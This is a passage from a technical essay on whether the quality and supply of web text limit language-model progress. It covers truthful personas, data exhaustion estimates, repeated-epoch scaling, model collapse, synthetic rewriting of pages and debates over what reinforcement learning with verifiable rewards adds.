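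"Reliable" in this experiment also means only that a source agrees with the rest of the text. If most pages repeated a myth, a page correcting it would be less useful for predicting the others, and a model might learn to give that page less weight. The correct page would need some other sign of quality, such as accuracy on subjects where most pages are right.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest how signs that a writer is accurate might carry over from one subject to another. Writers who are usually right may also share a formal style or other beliefs. A model could learn to recognize these writers as a group, which the researchers call a truthful persona, and predict that an unfamiliar member will be right about a new subject too.

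To test this, they trained very small models on equations from imaginary writers. Each mathematical symbol had a true and a false meaning. For example, one symbol might truly mean addition, so 3 and 2 would give 5, but some writers might treat it as subtraction and write 1. In one version of the text, two writers were usually right about all four symbols and a third was usually wrong about all of them. In the other version, each of the three was usually right about only two symbols, so there was no truthful group.

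Both versions included four more writers, whose work the model saw for only three of the symbols. The researchers tested what it predicted these writers would say about the fourth. When the text included a truthful group, the model predicted true answers from a writer who had been right about the other three symbols and false answers from one who had been wrong. Without such a group, its predictions showed no clear pattern, and it predicted false answers from the most truthful writer.

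The researchers had chosen at random which meaning of each symbol to call true, so the model would have learned the same two groups of writers if they had swapped the labels. It had learned which writers agreed with one another, but identifying the correct group would require other information. Simple classifiers could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activity, whichever writer it was predicting. If large models work the same way, later training may only need to change which answer they give.

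A test on Alpaca, a chat model, gives some support for this. Joshi and colleagues trained it on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of answers that human judges rated truthful rose from 31.7% to 58.0%. Training on false answers reduced the share to 6.7%, and training on ordinary trivia did not help.

Part of the improvement may have come from learning clues in the test's wording. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 30.7%, so what the model learned did affect its answers to these questions, but the evidence for this is clearer when it was trained on false answers than on true ones.

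### The limit set by evidence

Premise 3 is therefore false if "that text" means the average page, and often false even if it means the best single author. A model can learn patterns that the people who recorded them missed, average out unrelated mistakes, and draw on many specialists. But it has no similar way to correct a false claim that nearly all its sources share, unless the text contains a reason to doubt it.

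None of these results shows a model going beyond the best evidence in its text. The chess models learned from good moves that weak players had made, and the imaginary doctors' notes contained the connection between bats and fever. But text can support conclusions that nobody has yet drawn from it, so a model limited by the evidence in its text may still be able to go far beyond anything people have written.

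Historical text offers a way to test how much of that room a model can use. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. They repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

A much smaller experiment gives little sign of such an ability. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 110 million parameters whose training text placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally produced phrases close to the idea that the Earth moves, but these were chance recombinations of words, not a consistent theory. A model of that size has trouble writing coherently about anything, so its failure is weak evidence about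 larger models.

Einstein developed general relativity largely from evidence that was in print by 1911, including an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for half a century. A model that repeated his discovery from the same evidence would have reached a theory that no author in its training text had. It might also have predicted how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight, but it could not have checked the prediction against text from 1911, because astronomers first measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919.

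## Whether human text runs out or is spoiled by machine text

Premise 4 of the argument from data quality is that no other source of training makes up for the faults of web text. The simplest remedy would be more text, because a larger collection has more rare facts, more varied wording and more independent sources. Critics doubt that developers can keep adding text, because they may soon run out of human writing and because a growing share of new web pages comes from language models.

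### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised it in 2024. They estimate that Google's index covers about 250 billion pages with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they put the total at 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

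Much of this text is of little use, but developers can train on the rest more than once. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making models much worse. They treat repeated training on the same text as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. A fifth of the 510 trillion tokens, multiplied by four, is about 400 trillion, close to their central estimate of the usable stock.

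The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach about 330 trillion tokens in 2028, the researchers' median date for a training run that uses the whole stock, with a range of 2026 to 2032. In the 2022 version, the researchers expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, but newer evidence showed that well-filtered web pages can be better training text than collections chosen by people.

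Growth in training data may have slowed since then. The same trend would give about 58 trillion tokens in 2026, while Held puts recent models with downloadable parameters at 15 to 40 trillion. The leading laboratories do not publish their figures, so the date when human text runs out remains uncertain.

Other human text exists, but it is hard to get. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate users' privacy. Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

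If text runs out, developers can still train on what they have, but they can't add more. The scaling law gives a rough estimate of the improvement they would miss. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the part of the loss due to limited text is 0.163 at 1.4 trillion tokens, 0.084 at 15 trillion and 0.034 at 400 trillion, the whole usable stock. If the formula holds that far, going from 15 trillion tokens to 400 trillion would lower the loss by 0.05, less than the 0.08 reduction from going from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion.

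### Peak data

Ilya Sutskever made the shortage famous in a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. He said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. He compared data to a fossil fuel and said that the world had reached "peak data". Estimates cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) support the comparison, with web text growing by 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold.

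In an interview with Patel in November 2025, Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected a return to an age of research. He still thought pretraining would run out of data, but he was more concerned that models generalize much worse than people do. This concern is closer to Bach's objection than to the argument about data quality, since a model that learned as efficiently as people do would already have more than enough text.

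### How far repetition stretches a fixed stock

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, the 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues that found four epochs almost as good as fresh text, also measured what happens beyond that. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the results, further epochs bring worthwhile gains up to about 16, and the gains end at about 40. Muennighoff and colleagues described this with a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

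effective tokens = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15.4. While R is small, each repeated pass is worth nearly as much as a pass over the same number of new tokens. As R grows, the exponential term shrinks towards zero, so further passes add almost nothing.

DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, while the training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 used 15 trillion, according to Su and colleagues. The table applies the formula to that run and to three longer ones:

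| Training tokens | Epochs of DCLM-Baseline | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 3.9 | 14 trillion |
| 40 trillion | 10.5 | 31 trillion |
| 60 trillion | 15.8 | 40 trillion |
| 150 trillion | 39.5 | 58 trillion |

A developer could therefore train a model like Llama 3.1 on DCLM-Baseline alone and lose little, but at 40 trillion tokens, nearly a quarter of the training would be wasted. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that the formula's result cannot exceed U × (1 + R\*), here about 62 trillion tokens, however long training continues.

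Even these figures may be too optimistic for very large models. Muennighoff and colleagues used models with up to 9 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extrapolates from a newer scaling law and finds that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained on roughly the amount of text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. Its recommended number of epochs falls as models and datasets grow. The formula also implies that extra passes never hurt, but in practice they eventually can.

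### Getting more from the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become if developers had unlimited compute but a fixed amount of text. They trained models on 200 million tokens from DCLM. With the usual training settings, the loss rose if a model had too many parameters or trained for too many epochs, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

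Kim and colleagues first changed the weight decay, a setting that discourages memorization. Fang and colleagues had doubled it, but Kim and colleagues found that the best value for their larger models was about 30 times the standard one. With that change, bigger models always performed better.

The second change was to train several models on the same text, with different random starting points and page orders, and average their predictions. The models seem to pick up different patterns from the same pages. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the researchers predicted for a single model of unlimited size.

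| Training method | Estimated lowest loss | Text needed by the usual method to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Ensemble of unlimited size and number | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and nobody can train an unlimited ensemble. The best ensemble the researchers actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and its improvement was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text.

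Running several models for every answer takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained one small model on a mixture of the original text and new text written by an ensemble of eight models. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of the same size.

They then tried the method on a more practical task, further training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens. The comparison gives the ensemble an advantage, because the single model used an earlier study's settings and made one set of predictions instead of eight.

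The pretraining experiments used up to 1.6 billion tokens, while Llama 3.1 used more than 9,000 times as many. The fitted curves suggest that the advantage stays roughly constant as the amount of text grows. If so, 3.8 trillion tokens could be as useful for training as almost 20 trillion, but checking this would take a far larger experiment.

### How rare cases vanish

A developer who runs short of human text can use a model to generate more training text. The best-known objection is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually produce text that is less like the original.

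Suppose that in a collection of 100 pages, 90 are about football and the other 10 each cover a different rare subject, one of them beekeeping. A model that learns these proportions perfectly gives beekeeping a probability of 1%. It writes 100 new pages, and a second model trains only on those.

The chance that none of the new pages is about beekeeping is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case the second model gives beekeeping a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. By luck there might instead be two pages about beekeeping, and the second model would then give it 2%. A rare subject can therefore grow for a while, but it never returns once it reaches zero. If each new model trains only on 100 pages by the one before, the rare subjects disappear like this:

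| Times a model has rewritten the collection | Rare subjects left, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 |

Eventually a single subject fills all 100 pages, and there is a 90% chance that it is football. Every model in this example learned its text perfectly, so the loss is due entirely to chance in what each one wrote. Larger collections slow this down. With a million pages, a subject at 1% would be safe for a very long time, but a subject with one page would be in the same danger as beekeeping.

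Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024) that collapse must happen in a simple case like this one. They point out that real models make it worse by learning imperfectly. To test for collapse in a language model, they took one with 125 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, the model wrote the next 64, and its output became the training text for the next model.

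Later models increasingly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, as the example predicts. They also produced some strange text that the first model would never have written. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the fifth model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into the training data for each new model, performance fell only slightly.

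The experiment used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out rare ones. Low temperature has a similar effect. Favouring likely answers removes scattered errors, as it did for the chess models, but it also removes rare facts from the text that models generate to train later models.

### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

In the example, each collection replaced the one before. If developers instead keep the original 100 pages and add each new batch to them, the page about beekeeping stays in the collection. After ten batches, at least one of the 1,100 pages would be about beekeeping, and on average the subject would keep its 1% share.

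In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on a collection of short children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old stories or was added to them to train the next model. The loss rose with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added.

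The later models in the second group had more text, so the researchers also tried replacing all the old stories with a growing number of new ones. The loss still rose, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered apart from the amount of text. Because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed reference text, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

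The researchers also worked out the mathematics for a much simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. These are the errors after 100 rounds, relative to the error after one:

| What happens to earlier data | Growth of the error | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New data replace them | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 100 |
| A growing amount of new data replaces them | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | 5.2 |
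| New data join them | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | At most 1.64 |

The last sum never exceeds 1.645, however many rounds there are. When each round adds new data to the old, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the total, which limits how much their noise can distort the next model.

Synthetic text may still do harm when a model avoids collapse. In an image experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the error still rose slowly when they kept the original photographs of faces, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a result that a model trained on a large amount of accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

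Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some researchers use the term for any increase in error, and others only for error that grows without limit. In the Wikipedia experiment, the measure of error rose to between 12.5% and 50% above its starting point and then levelled off, which is collapse by the first definition but not by the second.

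Schaeffer and colleagues think the worst forecasts depend on practices that no sensible developer would follow, especially deleting all earlier data after each round. They still regard the disappearance of rare cases as a real threat. This risk is more relevant to the argument from data quality, because a model can have a good average loss and still be much worse on obscure subjects.

### How much of the web machines now write

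Developers choose how much synthetic text to add to a dataset, but they have less control over how much a web crawl brings in. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 74% of newly indexed pages may contain text that a model wrote or edited. It also cites a roughly fourfold rise between 2023 and 2025 in the share of machine-written text among top search results.

The 74% figure is a projected upper estimate of the share of new pages that contain any machine-written or machine-edited text. It would include an article whose author used a chatbot to tidy one paragraph, so the share of new words that models write could be far lower. Anyone who wants text from before chatbots can still use Common Crawl's older crawls.

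Keeping old crawls and adding new ones is close to the setup that avoided collapse in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments. But old crawls contain no human writing about recent events, so developers depend on new pages for those, and many of these pages may repeat the same model's account, including its mistakes.

### Rewriting web pages

Developers now use synthetic text on a large scale, as NVIDIA did in Nemotron-CC, and much of it is rewritten web pages. Typically, a developer gives a model a page and asks for a clearer version, a list of questions and answers, or a worked problem based on it. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), an early paper on the method, attributes the benefit of training on rewritten text to its better quality and wider range of styles, some of which are close to those of the tests used to evaluate models.

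Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of natural and synthetic text. The natural text was unfiltered English Common Crawl. To make the synthetic text, a model with 7 billion parameters rewrote some pages in the style of an encyclopaedia and others as questions and answers. It also wrote new textbook chapters about keywords from the crawl.

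At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds natural pages reached the same loss on other text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural pages alone. The best share of rewritten text settled at about 30%. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training on the raw crawl, and training only on the textbooks gave a clearly higher loss. Making the textbooks a third of the mixture helped when training was long enough, but the advantage seemed to shrink in larger models.

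Rewriting avoided the harm that the proof about 0.1% would suggest, at least over a single round, but the textbooks showed signs of it. A plausible reason is that a rewritten page still takes its content from something a person wrote, while a textbook chapter generated from a few keywords draws mostly on what the model already knows. Kang and colleagues also found that replacing an 8-billion-parameter rewriter with a 70-billion-parameter one made the text no better for training, and sometimes worse.

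The speed-up may partly reflect how poor the raw crawl was, since filtering would have removed some of the same faults. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) made a harder comparison, between rewritten pages and DCLM, the best of the filtered datasets they tried. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Training on DCLM alone gave an average score of 13.77 across 12 tests.

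| Form of the rewritten pages | Rewritten pages only | Half rewritten, half natural |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All four forms beat DCLM when mixed with natural pages, but only the mathematics problems beat it on their own. With a better rewriting model, tables reached 17.18. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, reports that rewriting also helped at 8 billion parameters, where its text beat Nemotron-CC's synthetic text by 2.6 percentage points. It reports that training was up to 7.7 times faster than on open web data. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

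Niklaus and colleagues got the best scores with 60% to 80% synthetic text, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The difference is probably because Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary human text, while Niklaus and colleagues used tests. Question-and-answer pages give a model practice in the test format. Most of Niklaus and colleagues' gains were in reading comprehension and factual knowledge. On PIQA and HellaSwag, which test everyday common sense, models trained on rewritten pages did worse than those trained on DCLM.

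The most useful result for premise 4 comes from Niklaus and colleagues, who took pages that a classifier had rated lowest for educational value, had a model rewrite them as tutorials, and mixed these in equal parts with highly rated pages. Training on the mixture gave a score of 12.99, compared with 11.82 for highly rated pages alone and 8.83 for the poor pages without rewriting. At least for small models, text that a strict filter would discard was more useful, once rewritten, than additional good pages.

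Mathematics problems written by a model called SmolLM2 were better for training than those written by Qwen 3, though SmolLM2 gave a full solution only 68% of the time and Qwen 3 produced a complete problem and solution every time in a sample of 1,000. Qwen 3's outputs were less varied, and in a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 opened with the word "Problem". Niklaus and colleagues think such uniformity leaves a model with less to learn.

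The success of so many incomplete solutions also shows that rewriting can raise test scores without making the text more accurate. Rewriting a page can give a model the varied wording that made facts usable in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, but it adds no evidence about whether those facts are true. If the original page includes the false claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the rewriting model may turn it into a clear question with a wrong answer stated as fact.

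## What training after pretraining adds

Rewriting a web page can make its content easier to learn, but it can't make a false claim true. The second half of premise 4 is that later training doesn't correct such faults either. The main candidate for correcting them is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model tries tasks and an automatic check, such as an answer key, software tests or a proof checker, determines which attempts succeeded.

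### Eight attempts at one problem

Take the question of how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, a divisor can contain from zero to three 2s, from zero to two 3s, and either one 5 or none. That gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 divisors. A tempting mistake is to multiply the powers themselves, 3 × 2 × 1, and answer 6. GRPO, a common version of the training, would use the question like this:

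1. The model writes eight separate answers, including the working. Suppose two reach 24, four reach 6, and two list the divisors one at a time, miss a couple and reach 22.
2. A program compares each final number with the stored answer. The two answers of 24 get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0.
3. The program subtracts the average reward, 0.25, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. Each right answer now has a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
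4. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right answers slightly more probable and those in the wrong answers slightly less, in proportion to the scores.

Each adjustment is small, but they add up over thousands of problems. If every round on problems like this one multiplied the odds of choosing the right method by 1.5, ten rounds would raise its probability from 25% to 95%. Because the program checks only the final number, training also reinforces any pointless or mistaken step in a right answer. Over many attempts these errors mostly cancel out, since useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

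The reward does not depend on web text. If most web pages about divisors made the mistake that leads to 6, pretraining would make 6 a more likely answer, but this training would make it less likely each time the model gave it. Krestnikov's models did not favour correct solutions over a consistent false rule, or the reverse, because nothing in their text showed which was right. An answer key supplies that information. Someone still has to make sure the key is correct, and web text still influences which methods the model tries first.

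Many tasks have no such answer key. No program can check whether an essay is insightful or a business plan will work. A developer could write a key for well-known myths, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. But learning the answer to one myth helps little with the next, whereas a method for counting divisors works on every number.

For tasks like essay writing, developers can have people or another model grade the answers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes spending extra compute on graders that assess more than whether an answer passes a test. But a grader that is itself a language model also learned from web text and may share its mistakes.

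Automatic checks can be faulty too. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks and their checks) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

### The dispute over new ability

Patel's Skeptic said in 2023 that nobody had shown reinforcement learning adding to a model's underlying abilities. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Here is an invented case with two problems:

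| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A per attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, yet it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment,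 the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

A base model might reach a right answer by luck in so many attempts, so Yue and colleagues checked its reasoning on the hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved. For 24 out of 25, at least one attempt had sound reasoning. The results were similar in programming, where an incorrect program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have written them itself. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models find known solutions more reliably but did not teach them new reasoning.

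The study found that distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did widen the range of problems the trained model could solve. This doesn't explain how the stronger model acquired its ability. The study also did not settle whether much longer reinforcement learning would change the result.

The web is full of mathematics and programming, so pretraining text probably included most of the methods that base models needed. A later study, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), also reports that gains in mathematics mostly draw on what the base model already knows. But on artificially generated logic puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining text, reinforcement learning widened the range of problems that models could solve.

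*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a larger effect. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages on 742 similar puzzles, it solved all 100. Its original success rate was probably below one in 4,000, since all 12,800 attempts failed. The model may have had some trace of the ability before this training, but too little to be useful.

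### Learning to use a search tool

Reinforcement learning may also add more when a model can act and see the results. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two separate lookups. Others needed a chain, such as finding a film's director and then looking up that person's nationality. The researchers gave each model 64 attempts at 100 questions of each type:

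| Type of question | Newly solved after training | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate lookups | 5 | 1 |
| Two chained lookups | 5 | 1 |

The last row, which Zhai and colleagues see as evidence of new ability, is weak evidence because a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The mathematics row also shows how much the results can shift on a subject the training did not include.

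A second comparison is more convincing. The researchers trained another copy of the model to imitate example solutions to the same 200 training questions. On chained lookups, learning from its own attempts helped the model more than imitation did. The reinforcement learning model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and missed only one that the imitation-trained model solved. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time.

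Even so, the researchers' analysis suggests that the model mainly shifted towards strategies it already had. The improvement came more from how it used search results than from what it searched for.

### The position in late 2026

Researchers still disagree about what training after pretraining adds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that further training of a 14-billion-parameter model raised the share of problems it solved in one attempt (pass@1) by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that such training changed which answers a model gave, but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

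On the other side, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested whether the gains come only from favouring answers the base model was already likely to give. Making those answers even more likely, much as a low temperature does, did not consistently match the gains from training on competition mathematics. In one example, the base model missed an overlap between two groups of solutions, while the trained model checked for it.

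Some of the disagreement may come from how developers run the training. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), standard training made a model lose 6.3% of the problems it could originally solve and gain 5.4% new ones. A modified version of the training reduced the loss to 2.8% and raised the gain to 6.3%.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the losses to continued training on problems that a model already solves often. When training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail all eight attempts, so many of these problems are probably difficult but not impossible.

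If all eight attempts fail, the average reward and every score are zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers can make this less common with a curriculum that starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that curriculum training can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

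The abilities this training adds can also be narrow. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes models that learned the intended strategy on the training tasks but fell back on a more brittle one in unfamiliar subjects. This resembles the failures Marcus emphasizes. Bad web text cannot be the only cause here, because the models had learned a better strategy and did not apply it.

The Skeptic's claim is therefore too strong, although it describes much of what happens on familiar problems. It also matters less for AGI than it might seem, because making a model more reliable on short steps lets it complete longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a task of 20 independent steps about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time. If a long task has no check at the end, nobody can pick the one good attempt out of 256, so a base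 model's rare successes are of little use.

### Capability at equal pretraining loss

Comparing finished models with similar pretraining loss gives a rough idea of how much later training adds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning has no effect on this loss. He was replying to an OpenAI proposal to limit the pace of AI development by capping pretraining loss.

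*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

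The best score on Epoch AI's own index has risen by 16.6 points a year, so if the two versions of the index use a similar scale, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about 16 months of progress at that rate. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below o3. The gap in scores was smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140 despite having almost the same loss.

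*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Some of the rest probably comes from better example answers and from o3's longer reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning useful, so their effects are hard to separate.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) gives a broader estimate, based on 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text published after the models' training data ended, then fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's capability score from its release date and the base model's loss.

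At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best score among such models. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code or other text.

This suggests that about half of the progress would have happened even if base models had stopped improving. Reinforcement learning may not have produced all of that half, because finished models also benefit from better example answers and distillation. Ivanov also doubts whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' models.

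The share may have been higher at OpenAI for a time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's loss curve that almost all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, and that pretraining has since begun to improve again.

The timing of AI progress is consistent with a large contribution from training after pretraining. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025, and suggests that the company scaled up this kind of training later. But Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*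 that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are hard to check, since its benchmarks lean towards programming and mathematics.

People in the field draw different lessons from these figures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who proposed capping pretraining loss, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that later methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, AGI may not require further improvements in web text.

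### Sutton's objection to imitation

Some critics think language models are the wrong starting point. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued this in a September 2025 interview with Patel. He said that language models imitate people, by learning what a person would say next, instead of learning from experience. An animal learns what will happen if it acts in a certain way, and can notice when it was wrong.

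Sutton thinks learning needs a goal, because a goal makes some actions better than others. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. He also objects that a deployed model does not learn from normal use.

He objects to training on text of any quality. Even flawless text would be a record of what other people did and said, and a model trained on it would still be imitating them. His objection therefore doesn't support the argument from data quality, though both lead to doubts about scaling.

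Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards answers part of the objection, because the model acts toward a goal and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. When Patel pointed to models' success in mathematics, Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. Writing and testing software is closer to what he wants, because running the code may produce results the model did not predict.

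This training also usually ends before release, so a released model may make the same mistake with two users without learning from either. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage reflects the same weakness.

### LeCun's case for another architecture

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, wants to change what models predict because, he argues, text carries too little information about the physical world. In his lectures he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second. That comes to around 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as 30 trillion tokens of text.

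In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposes a system built around a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions so that the system can plan. It would learn largely from video and other sensory data. The system would turn each scene into an abstract description and predict how that changes, because predicting every pixel would waste effort on details such as the movement of leaves.

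This too is mainly an objection to text in general, since making text more accurate doesn't add any video to it. The comparison in bytes is less informative than it seems, because neighbouring moments of vision are nearly identical. But the leading models were weak at judging positions and counting objects in Humanity's First Exam, which gives his concern some support.

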